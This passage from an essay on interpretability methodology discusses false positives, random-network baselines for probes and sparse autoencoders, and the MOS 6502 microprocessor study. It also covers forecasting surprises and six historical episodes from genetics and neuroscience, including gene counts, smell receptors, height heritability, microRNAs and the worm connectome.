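A series of findings can show whether surprises are becoming more or less common, but a single finding can't. If the team found all eight of its kinds of mechanism in its first 15 studies, it has reason to think the list is nearly complete for behaviours of that sort. It has no such reason if the last three kinds appeared in studies 31, 35 and 39. Ecologists make a similar judgement by plotting the number of species found against sample size and looking for the point where the curve flattens.

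It takes a long run of studies that find nothing new to show that the curve has flattened. If each study has a 7.5% chance of finding a new kind, ten in a row will find none 46% of the time. The probability of finding none falls below 5% only after 39 studies. A new model or tool also interrupts the run, because the team may then be searching a different population.

Counting new kinds doesn't capture surprises about size, such as finding thirty components where the team expected five. Measuring those requires a forecast written down before each study. Paulo and Belrose say one might have expected more overlap than the 42% they found, but they don't say how much more, so a reader can't tell whether the result was slightly or far below expectations.

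Anyone who says that surprises in interpretability are becoming rarer should be able to point to a record of forecasts. For each study, including those that went as expected, the record would need a date, a predicted range for the size of the mechanism, and a probability that the mechanism would be of a kind already on the list.

Suppose the team gives a 90% range each time, and the true number falls outside it in 8 of the first 20 studies but only 3 of the next 20. The drop is encouraging, but if the 11 misses were scattered at random over the 40 studies, three or fewer would land in the second half about 8% of the time. The team could also have reduced its misses by giving wider ranges, so it has to record whether the ranges stayed as narrow as before.

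## Whether the surprising result is true

This report has so far assumed that the hypothetical team's finding about the thirty components is correct, but the team may be wrong. Its threshold could have been too lenient, or its method might find patterns in anything. A log of surprises that includes false ones would make a model seem stranger than it is.

### Why surprising results are false more often

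Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines testing 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. The tests detect 80% of the drugs that work (their power) and wrongly report an effect for 5% of the 900 that don't (their false-positive rate). This gives 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positive results are true.

This is Bayes' rule again:

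share of positive results that are true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The prior is the share of such hypotheses that are true. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the effect is real. It therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, whatever the prior. If 10% of such hypotheses are true, a positive result raises the probability that the effect is real from 10% to 64%. If only 1% are true, the probability rises to about 14%, so the result is still probably false.

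| Share of such hypotheses that are true | Positive results that are true, with a 5% false-positive rate | With a 30% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 10% | 64% | 23% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

A team can easily reach a false-positive rate of 30%. If it tries seven independent analyses, each with a 5% rate, and reports whichever one works, its chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The extra attempts also make it more likely to detect a real effect, but with a 10% prior, even perfect power would raise the share of positive results that are true only from 23% to 27%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, lists this kind of flexibility among the things that make a finding less likely to be true, along with small studies, small effects and a large number of tested relationships. Low power also makes a finding less likely to be true.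 According to *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, the 64% falls to 40% with 30% power, which is common in neuroscience.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* points out that if at least 55% of scientists' hypotheses are right, no more than about 5% of their positive results are false. But this doesn't help with hypotheses that the researchers thought unlikely. Stronger evidence does help. Colquhoun's *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017) considers a result so extreme that chance alone would produce one like it only once in a thousand experiments. In a well-powered study, such a result favours a real effect by almost 100 to 1, but with a 10% prior there is still an 8% risk that it is false.

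A true result can also look bigger than it is. In Colquhoun's earlier paper, simulated experiments measured a difference whose true size was 1. Among the experiments that reached the usual significance threshold, the average measured difference was 1.14, because overestimates are more likely to reach it. When a mechanism's effect seems far larger than expected, some of the excess may be due to chance.

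Replication projects mostly fit this picture. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) describes repeats of 100 psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the repeats' effects were half as large on average. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that findings rated more surprising replicated less often. However, a second analysis of the same data was inconclusive about whether there is a link, so this evidence is weaker than the arithmetic argument.

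### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed how easily a standard neuroscience analysis can find something that isn't there. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

The scanner divided the search area into 8,064 small blocks called voxels. The researchers tested whether each voxel's signal changed when a photograph was on display, using a threshold that pure noise passes once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Noise alone should get about eight voxels past the threshold, and because neighbouring voxels have similar readings, false positives tend to form convincing clusters.

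The remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so a 5% risk of any false positive becomes a threshold of about 0.000006 per voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods, one that limits the risk of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. Neither method left any active voxels, even when the researchers raised the limit to 25%.

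Software for these corrections was already standard. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 used it. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 papers did, compared with 9 of 42 posters at one conference session.

The invented team could make the same mistake. If it tested 600 components and kept every one that passed a 5% threshold, it should expect thirty to pass by chance. Its surprising discovery would then be what we would expect from a model with no such mechanism.

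However, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that stricter thresholds hide real but weak effects in brain scans and make widespread activity look like a few isolated spots. They recommend also showing the weaker results, in fainter colours. A strict threshold could similarly make a mechanism of hundreds of weak components look like a circuit of five. Because a lenient threshold produces falsely large mechanisms and a strict one falsely small ones, the team should report how its component count changes with the threshold.

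### Explanations of random networks

*Dead salmon* has since become a name for a similar problem in AI research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses it for cases in which a method produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. To demonstrate this, the paper replaces all the parameters of BERT, an older language model from Google, with random numbers and runs the random network on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the network's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can tell positive reviews from negative ones to some extent.

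Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which ones go with praise. The paper therefore proposes a comparison with random networks instead of random guessing. Researchers apply the same method to the trained model and to many randomised copies, then calculate

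*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 20 fully randomised copies matches the trained model, *p* is 1/21, just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, and each comparison tests something different.

One use of this test compared BERT with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model detected sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the copies. In another model, Pythia 160M, a probe could partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers representing its name before any layer had processed them. The final layers of the trained model did better than randomised layers,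 so training had added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, random start or settings, or the researchers have not corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, as when researchers look for a small circuit and there isn't one.
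- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe finds information in the activations and the researchers conclude that the model uses it.

More data helps with estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. Neither is enough when several explanations fit.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

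Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied the trained models and three random versions: the model before any training, a version with all its parameters redrawn at random on the same scale as the trained ones, and a version that kept only the trained numbers for representing words. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

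The researchers trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. The model then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from random and trained networks got similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models.

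The average score did not reflect a difference between the features in the random networks and those in the trained models. In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. One was active on the word "small", and its description began with "Adjectives describing size". That is a fair description of the word, but it reveals nothing the network has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions.

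Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. A random network still transforms its input, and an autoencoder may describe that transformation correctly. There is also evidence that standard measures can detect training. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders on a trained billion-parameter Pythia model did better than those on a random one by most measures, though only slightly better on descriptions and worse on one measure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that checking whether features reappear from run to run separates trained from random models more clearly.

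Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They kept some of its parts at or close to random values and trained the rest. On real language models, these partly random versions scored 0.87 for descriptions, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. An editing test checked whether changing an autoencoder's entries could make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. The partly random versions scored 0.73 on this test, against 0.72 for normal autoencoders.

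Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, yet they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. A team could therefore get good scores and edit a model successfully with a list of features that is mostly wrong.

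### A microprocessor with no secrets

Researchers can use random networks to test a method for false findings, but they need a system they already understand to test whether it finds what is there. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what each one does. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed it the way neuroscientists analyse brains.

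"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain area. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games the chip was tested on. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to need as it starts. A careless reader might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is dedicated to running that game.

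Other methods had similar trouble. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those shown had a direct role in setting it. Different regions of the chip had their own rhythms, like regions of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how parts influence one another got some connections right and missed others. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Some of these matched real signals, namely the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but finding those signals doesn't explain how the chip computes.

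None of the analyses recovered the hierarchical organisation that electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and uses it to control a unit that does arithmetic on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The simulated chip is deterministic, so anyone who repeats the transistor experiment will get the same result. The result is accurate even though it supports a false claim. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Interpretability researchers are better placed to run such an experiment than most neuroscientists, because they can write prompts that differ in one respect. But they don't have an engineer's diagram to check their answer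 against, and a brain or a language model may be organised quite differently from a chip.

### When several explanations fit

A surprising account can also be correct without being the only correct one. *The Dead Salmons* gives two reasons. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as when several probes predict the same labels equally well but disagree on new data. The second is overdetermination, where the system contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone.

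In the paper's example of overdetermination, the input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. One team sets *B* to zero, sees that the output still matches the input, and concludes that *A* is the circuit. Another team sets *A* to zero and concludes that *B* is the circuit. Both experiments are sound. Collecting more inputs doesn't settle which circuit is right, and neither does preferring the smallest circuit, since each has one part.

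A different intervention does distinguish these explanations. If the input is 0 and we force *A* to be 1, the output becomes 1, which the team that believes only in *B* would not have predicted. Forcing *B* to be 1 instead refutes the *A*-only explanation in the same way, so only the explanation with both parts predicts both results. Overdetermination therefore calls for more varied interventions, whereas underspecification calls for restricting which explanations we accept, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be.

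In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and a backup might operate only in certain contexts. Until someone finds out, researchers can say only that either pathway is enough to produce the behavior. If the invented team finds that thirty components can close quotation marks, it has not ruled out that another thirty can too.

### Results that contradict the researchers' own expectations

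Researchers sometimes defend a surprising result by pointing out that they didn't want it. For example, Anthropic researchers expected a model to improvise its rhymes and found that it planned them. The argument is that people who read their hopes into the data would have found what they hoped for, so the result must come from the model, which suggests that the method works.

The argument has some force against the kind of error behind the early speed-of-light figures, because people who stop checking once they reach the expected value won't end up far from it. But a method can also fail by responding to noise, and its results then need not match what anyone expected.

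Suppose the invented team thinks there is a 60% chance that its method works, a 20% chance that it returns whatever the team expects, and a 20% chance that it mostly picks up noise. The team expected five components but finds far more.

| | Probability before | Chance of a number this high | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 60% | 15% | 47% |
| It returns what the team expects | 20% | 1% | 1% |
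| It mostly picks up noise | 20% | 50% | 52% |

The argument is correct that the surprise almost rules out bias towards the expected answer. But confidence in the method still falls, because noise is more likely than a working method to produce strange numbers. If noise had been no more likely than a working method to give such a high number, confidence would have risen to 74%. So the argument succeeds only when noise would rarely produce the result. A detailed result seems to meet this condition, but this should be checked, because even features in random networks have been given fluent descriptions.

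Researchers may also want to be surprised, since a strange result is easier to publish. A team that sincerely expects to find five components can still be pleased to find thirty. *Pandora's Box* describes a study that found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated.

Even a real surprise may reveal little about the mechanism. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* argues that in most surprising psychology experiments, the theory was already plausible and the surprise is that the method worked. Jonas and Kording expected the chip's activity to concentrate at a few frequencies, but it was spread over many, much as in a brain. The finding was genuine, but they learned almost nothing from it about how the chip computes.

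### Which checks rule out noise

A random baseline tests whether the method is biased or picking up noise, a possibility that the argument from contradicted expectation leaves open. The team would run its whole procedure, including its threshold, on randomised copies of the model. If it usually finds about thirty components there too, the discovery isn't evidence of a real mechanism. Suppose the team's result has an 80% chance of beating the random copies if the mechanism is real, and a 5% chance if the method is biased or picking up noise. If the result beats them, the team's confidence in the method rises from 47% to 93%.

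Retesting the team's thirty components on new sentences is an easy way to catch any that passed by chance. If all thirty had passed the 5% threshold by chance, only one or two should pass again.

Intervention tests whether the model uses what the researchers found, provided they predict the effect in advance and compare it with the effect of changing randomly chosen parts. The comparison matters because a score can look like good evidence on its own. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, an autoencoder's features scored 0.72, but partly random features scored 0.73.

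Replication by others can make even an unlikely claim probable. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, each independent success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. If 10% of similar hypotheses are true, a second success raises the probability from 64% to 97%. If only 1% are true, it raises the probability from 14% to 72%. Many claims don't replicate, however. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

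This multiplication assumes that the studies don't share a flaw. If a second group uses the same autoencoder, prompts and threshold, it may reproduce the first group's mistake, just as anyone could repeat the *Donkey Kong* transistor experiment and get the same misleading result. The second group would do better to use a different method and to fix its threshold before learning that the first group found thirty.

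## Six episodes from biology and neuroscience

The discoveries in this section have held up well, so the main question here is how each one changed the four beliefs about understanding, which concern the truth of an account, the reliability of methods, coverage, and prediction or control. Several are decades old, so we also know what came next.

### Fewer human genes than expected

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its plan included an estimate of 100,000 human genes, meaning stretches of DNA that encode a protein. In May 2000, at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, the bioinformatician Ewan Birney invited colleagues to bet on the true number. Bets cost a dollar each in the first year. According to Genome Biology's *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* (2003), 165 bets averaged 61,170 and ranged from 27,462 to 153,478.

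A count of 24,847 genes settled the contest in 2003. The average bet was about two and a half times that number, and even the lowest bet on that list was too high. Ledbetter and Utz report in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)* that there were more than 460 bets and that Lee Rowen won with 25,947. Later studies lowered the count to about 20,000.

So many people guessed too high because they shared the assumption that a human needed far more genes than a tiny worm, which biologists already knew had about 20,000. The data seemed to support this. *CHESS*, a paper on a newer gene catalogue, reports that estimates from short fragments of messenger RNA, the copies cells make of active genes, mostly fell between 50,000 and 100,000. But just before the betting opened, Hugues Roest-Crollius told the meeting that a comparison with the pufferfish genome pointed to about 30,000 human genes. Birney, who remembers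 thinking "This guy's mad!", bet 49,551.

The result raised coverage without anyone learning more about a single gene. If researchers had worked out what 5,000 protein-coding genes do, their coverage would have risen from 5% of 100,000 to 25% of 20,000. But the result counted against the method of counting fragments, and against the belief that the complexity of an animal's body predicts its number of genes. In the field's defence, Birney argues that scientists without data "revert to gossip and speculation", and that estimates improve quickly once data arrive. That is fair, since by April 2003 the serious estimates had fallen to between 27,000 and 29,000.

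The contest covered less than its name suggests, because its rules excluded genes whose final product is RNA instead of protein. The organisers thought these would be too hard to assess in time. According to *Open questions* (Salzberg, 2018), the Human Genome Project's 2001 paper reported 706 such genes, but by 2018 four competing catalogues each listed between about 14,700 and 18,500 genes for long non-coding RNAs alone. Biologists also learned that cells can cut and join the copies of a gene in different ways, possibly for up to 95% of human genes. The catalogues listed between 154,484 and 323,827 different RNA copies, though some of these may be errors that do nothing.

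The task therefore shrank to a fifth of its expected size if we count protein-coding genes, but grew if we count everything cells make from their genes. Salzberg still regards the whole history as progress because biologists know much more about human genes than they did in 1990, though coverage could still have fallen over that time.

### A large family of smell receptors

People see colours with three types of receptor, each sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths. Before 1991, nobody knew whether smell also relied on a few broadly tuned types of receptor or on many specialised ones.

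Linda Buck and Richard Axel looked for smell receptors in rats by searching for their genes. They assumed that the receptors would belong to a known class of proteins that cross the cell membrane seven times, would be related but varied, and would be made only in the smell-sensing tissue of the nose. They copied DNA sequences that resembled known members of the class. When they cut up one batch of copies, the pieces added up to far more than the length of the original, so the batch had to be a mixture of different genes. Their 1991 paper described 18 of these genes and estimated that rats have at least a hundred, perhaps several hundred. Later counts came to about a thousand in rats and mice and about 400 working ones in humans.

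The size of the family helped to answer an older question, which was how an animal can tell so many odours apart. In 1999, Buck and other colleagues showed that one receptor responds to several odour molecules and one molecule activates several receptors, so that an odour corresponds to a combination. If three receptors can each be on or off, they give only seven combinations apart from all being off. With 400 receptors, there are more than ten million ways to choose just three:

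400 × 399 × 398 / 6 = 10,586,800

This is an upper limit on what such a code could distinguish, not a count of the odours people can smell. Still, it shows why a larger mechanism was easier to understand than a small one would have been. If there had been only a handful of receptors, biologists would have had to find another explanation for fine distinctions between odours.

Confidence in the methods also rose, since Buck and Axel's assumptions about what to look for had led them to the right genes. The effect on coverage depends on whether we count individual receptors or the mechanism they share. Biologists had hundreds of new receptors to match with the molecules each one detects, and that work has been slow. But the receptors share a basic design, so a biologist who understood how one of them signals already knew much about the rest. Confidence in prediction rose least, because a chemist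 can't use a list of receptor genes to predict what a new molecule will smell like.

### Thousands of small influences on height

Studies of relatives suggest that inherited differences account for about 80% of the variation in height within a population, a share geneticists call heritability. Many hoped to trace it to a manageable number of genes using genome-wide association studies, which test a huge number of common DNA variants, usually single-letter differences, to see which are more frequent in taller people. By 2009, studies of tens of thousands of people had found about 40 relevant regions of the genome, but together these explained only about 5% of the variation in height. The unexplained part of the heritability became known as "missing heritability".

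The missing heritability might have been in rare variants that the studies did not measure, or in combinations of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The family studies might also have overestimated heritability. A new method showed that much of the missing heritability was already in the data. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010) analyzed 294,831 common variants together in 3,925 unrelated people instead of testing each variant individually. Together, the variants explained 45% of the variation in height. Most had effects too small to pass the earlier studies' strict threshold.

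Finding the individual variants took much larger samples. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants, compared with up to 3,290 in the largest earlier study. The variants lie in 7,209 segments covering about 21% of the genome. They explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, an average of about 0.003% each. The researchers call the map saturated for that group because it accounts for nearly all the variation that common variants can explain.

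In other populations, the same variants explain only about 10 to 20% of the variation in height, probably mainly because many of them don't affect height themselves but sit close to variants that do. People usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so one variant can serve as a marker for another, but these patterns differ between populations. The relevant regions and the sizes of their effects were similar across groups. A formula for predicting height can therefore predict poorly in a new population even when the underlying biology is much the same.

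Rare variants accounted for more of the missing share. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, online November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Across 34 traits, about 40 million common and rare variants captured on average 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. For height, the variants explained 71% of the variation, compared with 88% in the estimate from relatives, so about a fifth of its heritability is still missing. Two thirds is missing for the length of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. The average across traits is also less precise than it looks, because for several traits the variants seemed to explain more than all of the heritability, which can only be due to errors in the estimates.

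A gap like this can close because geneticists find more of the heritability, or because earlier estimates of heritability were too high. Relatives often share a home and a way of life as well as DNA, so it is difficult to separate the effects of genes and environment. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, had warned that sequencing more DNA would not remove such problems of method. That may be why people can accept the new figures and still disagree about what they mean. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, partisans on both sides agree that the study resolved the debate, but disagree about how.

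Of the four beliefs, the one about prediction gained the most. Geneticists can now predict a good part of the variation in height from DNA, at least in people of European ancestry, but nobody can describe the steps by which most of the 12,111 variants make a person taller. Yengo and colleagues found that identifying the broad biological pathways takes much smaller samples than identifying the individual genes. Coverage can therefore be high when counted by pathway but still low when counted by gene.

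Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) had proposed an explanation for such results in *An expanded view of complex traits*. The variants behind many traits are spread across most of the genome, including near genes with no obvious connection to the trait, though one might expect them to cluster in a few key pathways. They proposed that genes regulate one another so extensively that any gene active in the relevant cells can slightly affect the few that matter directly. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that the proposal was controversial, and that the number of genetic influences geneticists regard as "a lot" had been gradually rising for years.

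The result was less surprising to anyone who knew the theory. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* describes how the statistician R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that the combined effects of many genes can produce smooth variation in a trait. His model did not specify the number of genes, so the discovery of 12,000 variants supplied a missing number.

### A worm's oddity that turned out to be widespread

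The worm *C. elegans* repeats early stages of its development if its *lin-4* gene is faulty. Biologists expected the gene to make a protein, because the regulatory genes they knew of did. In 1993, Rosalind Lee, Rhonda Feinbaum and Victor Ambros reported that it makes a strand of RNA only about 22 letters long. A paper from Gary Ruvkun's laboratory in the same issue of *Cell* helped to show that this strand pairs with matching stretches in the messenger RNA of another gene, *lin-14*, and so reduces the amount of protein that cells make from it.

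For the next seven years, biologists mostly treated this as a peculiarity of worms because nobody had found anything like it in other animals. In hindsight, the lack of other examples was weak evidence, because nobody had sequenced an animal's whole genome before 1998, gene-finding programs looked for protein instructions, and the random mutations that geneticists use to discover genes rarely hit such a short target.

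In 2000, Ruvkun's laboratory described a second small RNA in the worm, *let-7*, and then found the same sequence in humans, fruit flies, molluscs and many other animals. By the end of 2001, three research groups had found about a hundred more of these small RNAs, now called microRNAs, in worms, flies and human cells. Even *lin-4* turned out to have relatives in mammals. *Saturation of the Human Phenome* mentions 637 human microRNA genes in a catalogue from around 2010.

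With Bayes' rule and some invented numbers, we can see why the second discovery changed so much more than the first. Suppose that in 1993 a biologist gave a probability of 5% to the idea that *lin-4* belonged to a widespread class. If it did, there was still an 80% chance that seven years of searching with the tools of the time would find no relatives, so the lack of them should have lowered the probability only to 4%. A second small RNA shared by worms and humans might then have had a probability of 0.5 if the class was widespread, and 0.005 if *lin-4* was a freak. The probability rises to

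0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.005) = 0.81

The biologist was not unreasonable to start at 5%. A mistake would have been to treat the seven quiet years as strong confirmation.

The account of how *lin-4* controls *lin-14* was correct in 1993 and remained so. After 2000, biologists lost confidence that they had a nearly complete list of the ways cells control their genes, and they trusted the methods that had overlooked hundreds of small RNAs less. The betting book at Cold Spring Harbor opened the same year *let-7* was reported, and its rules excluded RNA genes such as *let-7*.

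### Signals missing from a wiring diagram

The same worm has 302 neurons, and since 1986 biologists have had a diagram of the connections between them, drawn from electron microscope images. A diagram like this, called a connectome, records synapses, the contact points where neurons pass signals. It does not always show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

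To find out how signals actually travel, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons respond to light (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They activated one neuron at a time while recording the others, and repeated this in 113 worms. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found that one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 of them.

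They then compared these measurements with a computer model built from the wiring diagram. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to show larger ones. But over all pairs, the model predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, while others responded strongly where the model predicted almost no response.

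Randi and colleagues tested whether the diagram was complete and the model merely had the wrong connection strengths. They chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections, and the agreement improved but was still poor. They next studied mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals that drift from neurons to other cells without using a synapse. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, as would be expected if such signals were part of what the diagram lacked. For example, a neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in several distant neurons of normal worms, and weak responses or none in the mutants.

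This was good evidence for a missing layer of signals, but it left a lot unexplained. Only 53 pairs of neurons met the criteria for communicating purely outside synapses, though Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound. The agreement between wiring and responses was poor even in the mutants. The model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, and the effect of one neuron on another may depend on what the animal is doing. The worms were also immobilised and less active than normal ones.

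Researchers already knew that some signals bypass synapses. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, called it "well established" that these signals are critical to brain function. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a study of the wiring, had cautioned that wiring diagrams alone might not be enough to understand how nervous systems work. The gap was an example of specified ignorance. But researchers had not expected the signals to be so fast. Randi and colleagues had thought that synapses would carry most of what they could observe within 30 seconds, but some of the signals that bypassed synapses took effect in less than a second.

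Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, drafted a map of the missing layer. They combined data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which neurons have a receptor for it, and where the neurons lie. The network is dense and has no single centre, and biologists had hardly studied several of its hubs. The map shows possible signals, whereas Randi and colleagues measured actual ones. The two approaches support each other on at least one neuron type, AVD, which was among the top 25 hubs in a network predicted from gene expression and appeared often among the 53 pairs.

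These findings lowered confidence that the wiring diagram covered most of the ways neurons communicate and that it could be used to predict the worm's neural activity, though they did not show the diagram to be false. The measured map then predicted the activity of undisturbed neurons better than the wiring did. Modellers have since begun to test their models against the map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, compares its simulated responses with the map.

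### More facts about cell death and less understanding

Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* is about many accumulated findings rather than a single surprise. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves in an orderly way. The subject had grown from a quiet speciality into a crowded field. As researchers learned more, models that had seemed nearly complete no longer fit the facts, and attempts to develop drugs from them mostly failed. Lazebnik's paradox was that biologists seemed to understand the process less as they learned more about it.

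Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a radio with their usual methods. They would sort its parts by appearance, remove them one by one, and call a part crucial if the radio fell silent without it. They would still be unable to fix a radio that had all its parts but was wrongly tuned. The microprocessor study later used a similar approach on a simulated chip. Lazebnik thought biologists needed, more than further facts, a formal, quantitative language for describing how parts work together, like an engineer's circuit diagram.

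The paradox makes sense if "facts" and "understanding" refer to different beliefs. Suppose biologists know of 20 proteins involved in apoptosis, which form 190 pairs, and have tested 150 of the pairs (79%) for an interaction. They then discover 80 more proteins, which raises the number of pairs to 4,950, and bring the total tested to 1,000. They now have results for nearly seven times as many pairs, but the share they have tested has fallen to 20%.

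It is less clear that anyone's understanding declined. The drugs failed because the early models had been inadequate all along. Part of the apparent decline may have been researchers in Lazebnik's field realizing that they had overestimated how much they understood, like the people who tried to explain how a zipper works.

One reply is that biologists can manage without the circuit diagram. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that an organism differs from a radio because its operating information is written in its DNA, separately from the body that runs it. Someone who can edit DNA can therefore change an organism without deeply understanding the whole, much as a hacker changes software. The fourth belief combines the ability to change a system with the ability to predict the results, but a person may be able to make a change without being able to predict everything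 it will do. Kamoun's reply works best when one or a few genes control a trait. It helps much less with a trait like height, which depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect.

Others took up Lazebnik's suggestion. *The modular systems biology approach to investigate the control of apoptosis* stated in 2006 that biologists still lacked both complete knowledge of the molecules and the logic of how they regulate one another. As a reason to try formal models, it noted that such work had shown that even in glycolysis, a well-known process by which cells break down sugar, biologists had underestimated how much one step limits the speed of the whole process.

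By 2013, there were many models of cell death. *Mathematical modeling of apoptosis* describes one that covers the switch between survival, apoptosis and another form of programmed death. Other models covered a receptor that can trigger apoptosis but also other responses. In those models, the amounts of two proteins, procaspase-8 and c-FLIP, play a key role in the other responses. That resembles Lazebnik's badly tuned radio, in which every part is present but the settings are wrong. Useful drugs also came, though slowly. In 2016, US regulators approved venetoclax, a leukaemia drug that blocks a protein that keeps cancer cells from dying. To design it, biologists needed a correct account of what that protein does, but not a complete model of apoptosis.

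### More of the same, or a missing layer

Scientists can accommodate a very large surprise if the new items are of a kind they already know. There were far more smell receptors and height variants than many people had expected or hoped for, but researchers could find more of them by extending the methods they had. MicroRNAs and neuropeptide signals could not have been on the lists that people relied on. A program that looks for instructions for making proteins won't detect a gene that doesn't code for one, and a more careful electron microscope study of the worm's synapses would only have produced a better diagram of those synapses.

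At the time, however, both kinds of surprise can look like the same unexplained gap. In 2009, the known genetic variants explained about 5% of the variation in height. More variants of the same kind later filled most of the gap, although it had been reasonable to suspect that something of a different kind was missing. In the worm, by contrast, the predictions stayed poor even with the best possible strengths for the existing connections. It is therefore useful to test how much of the gap closes when researchers extend and fit the old account as well as they can.

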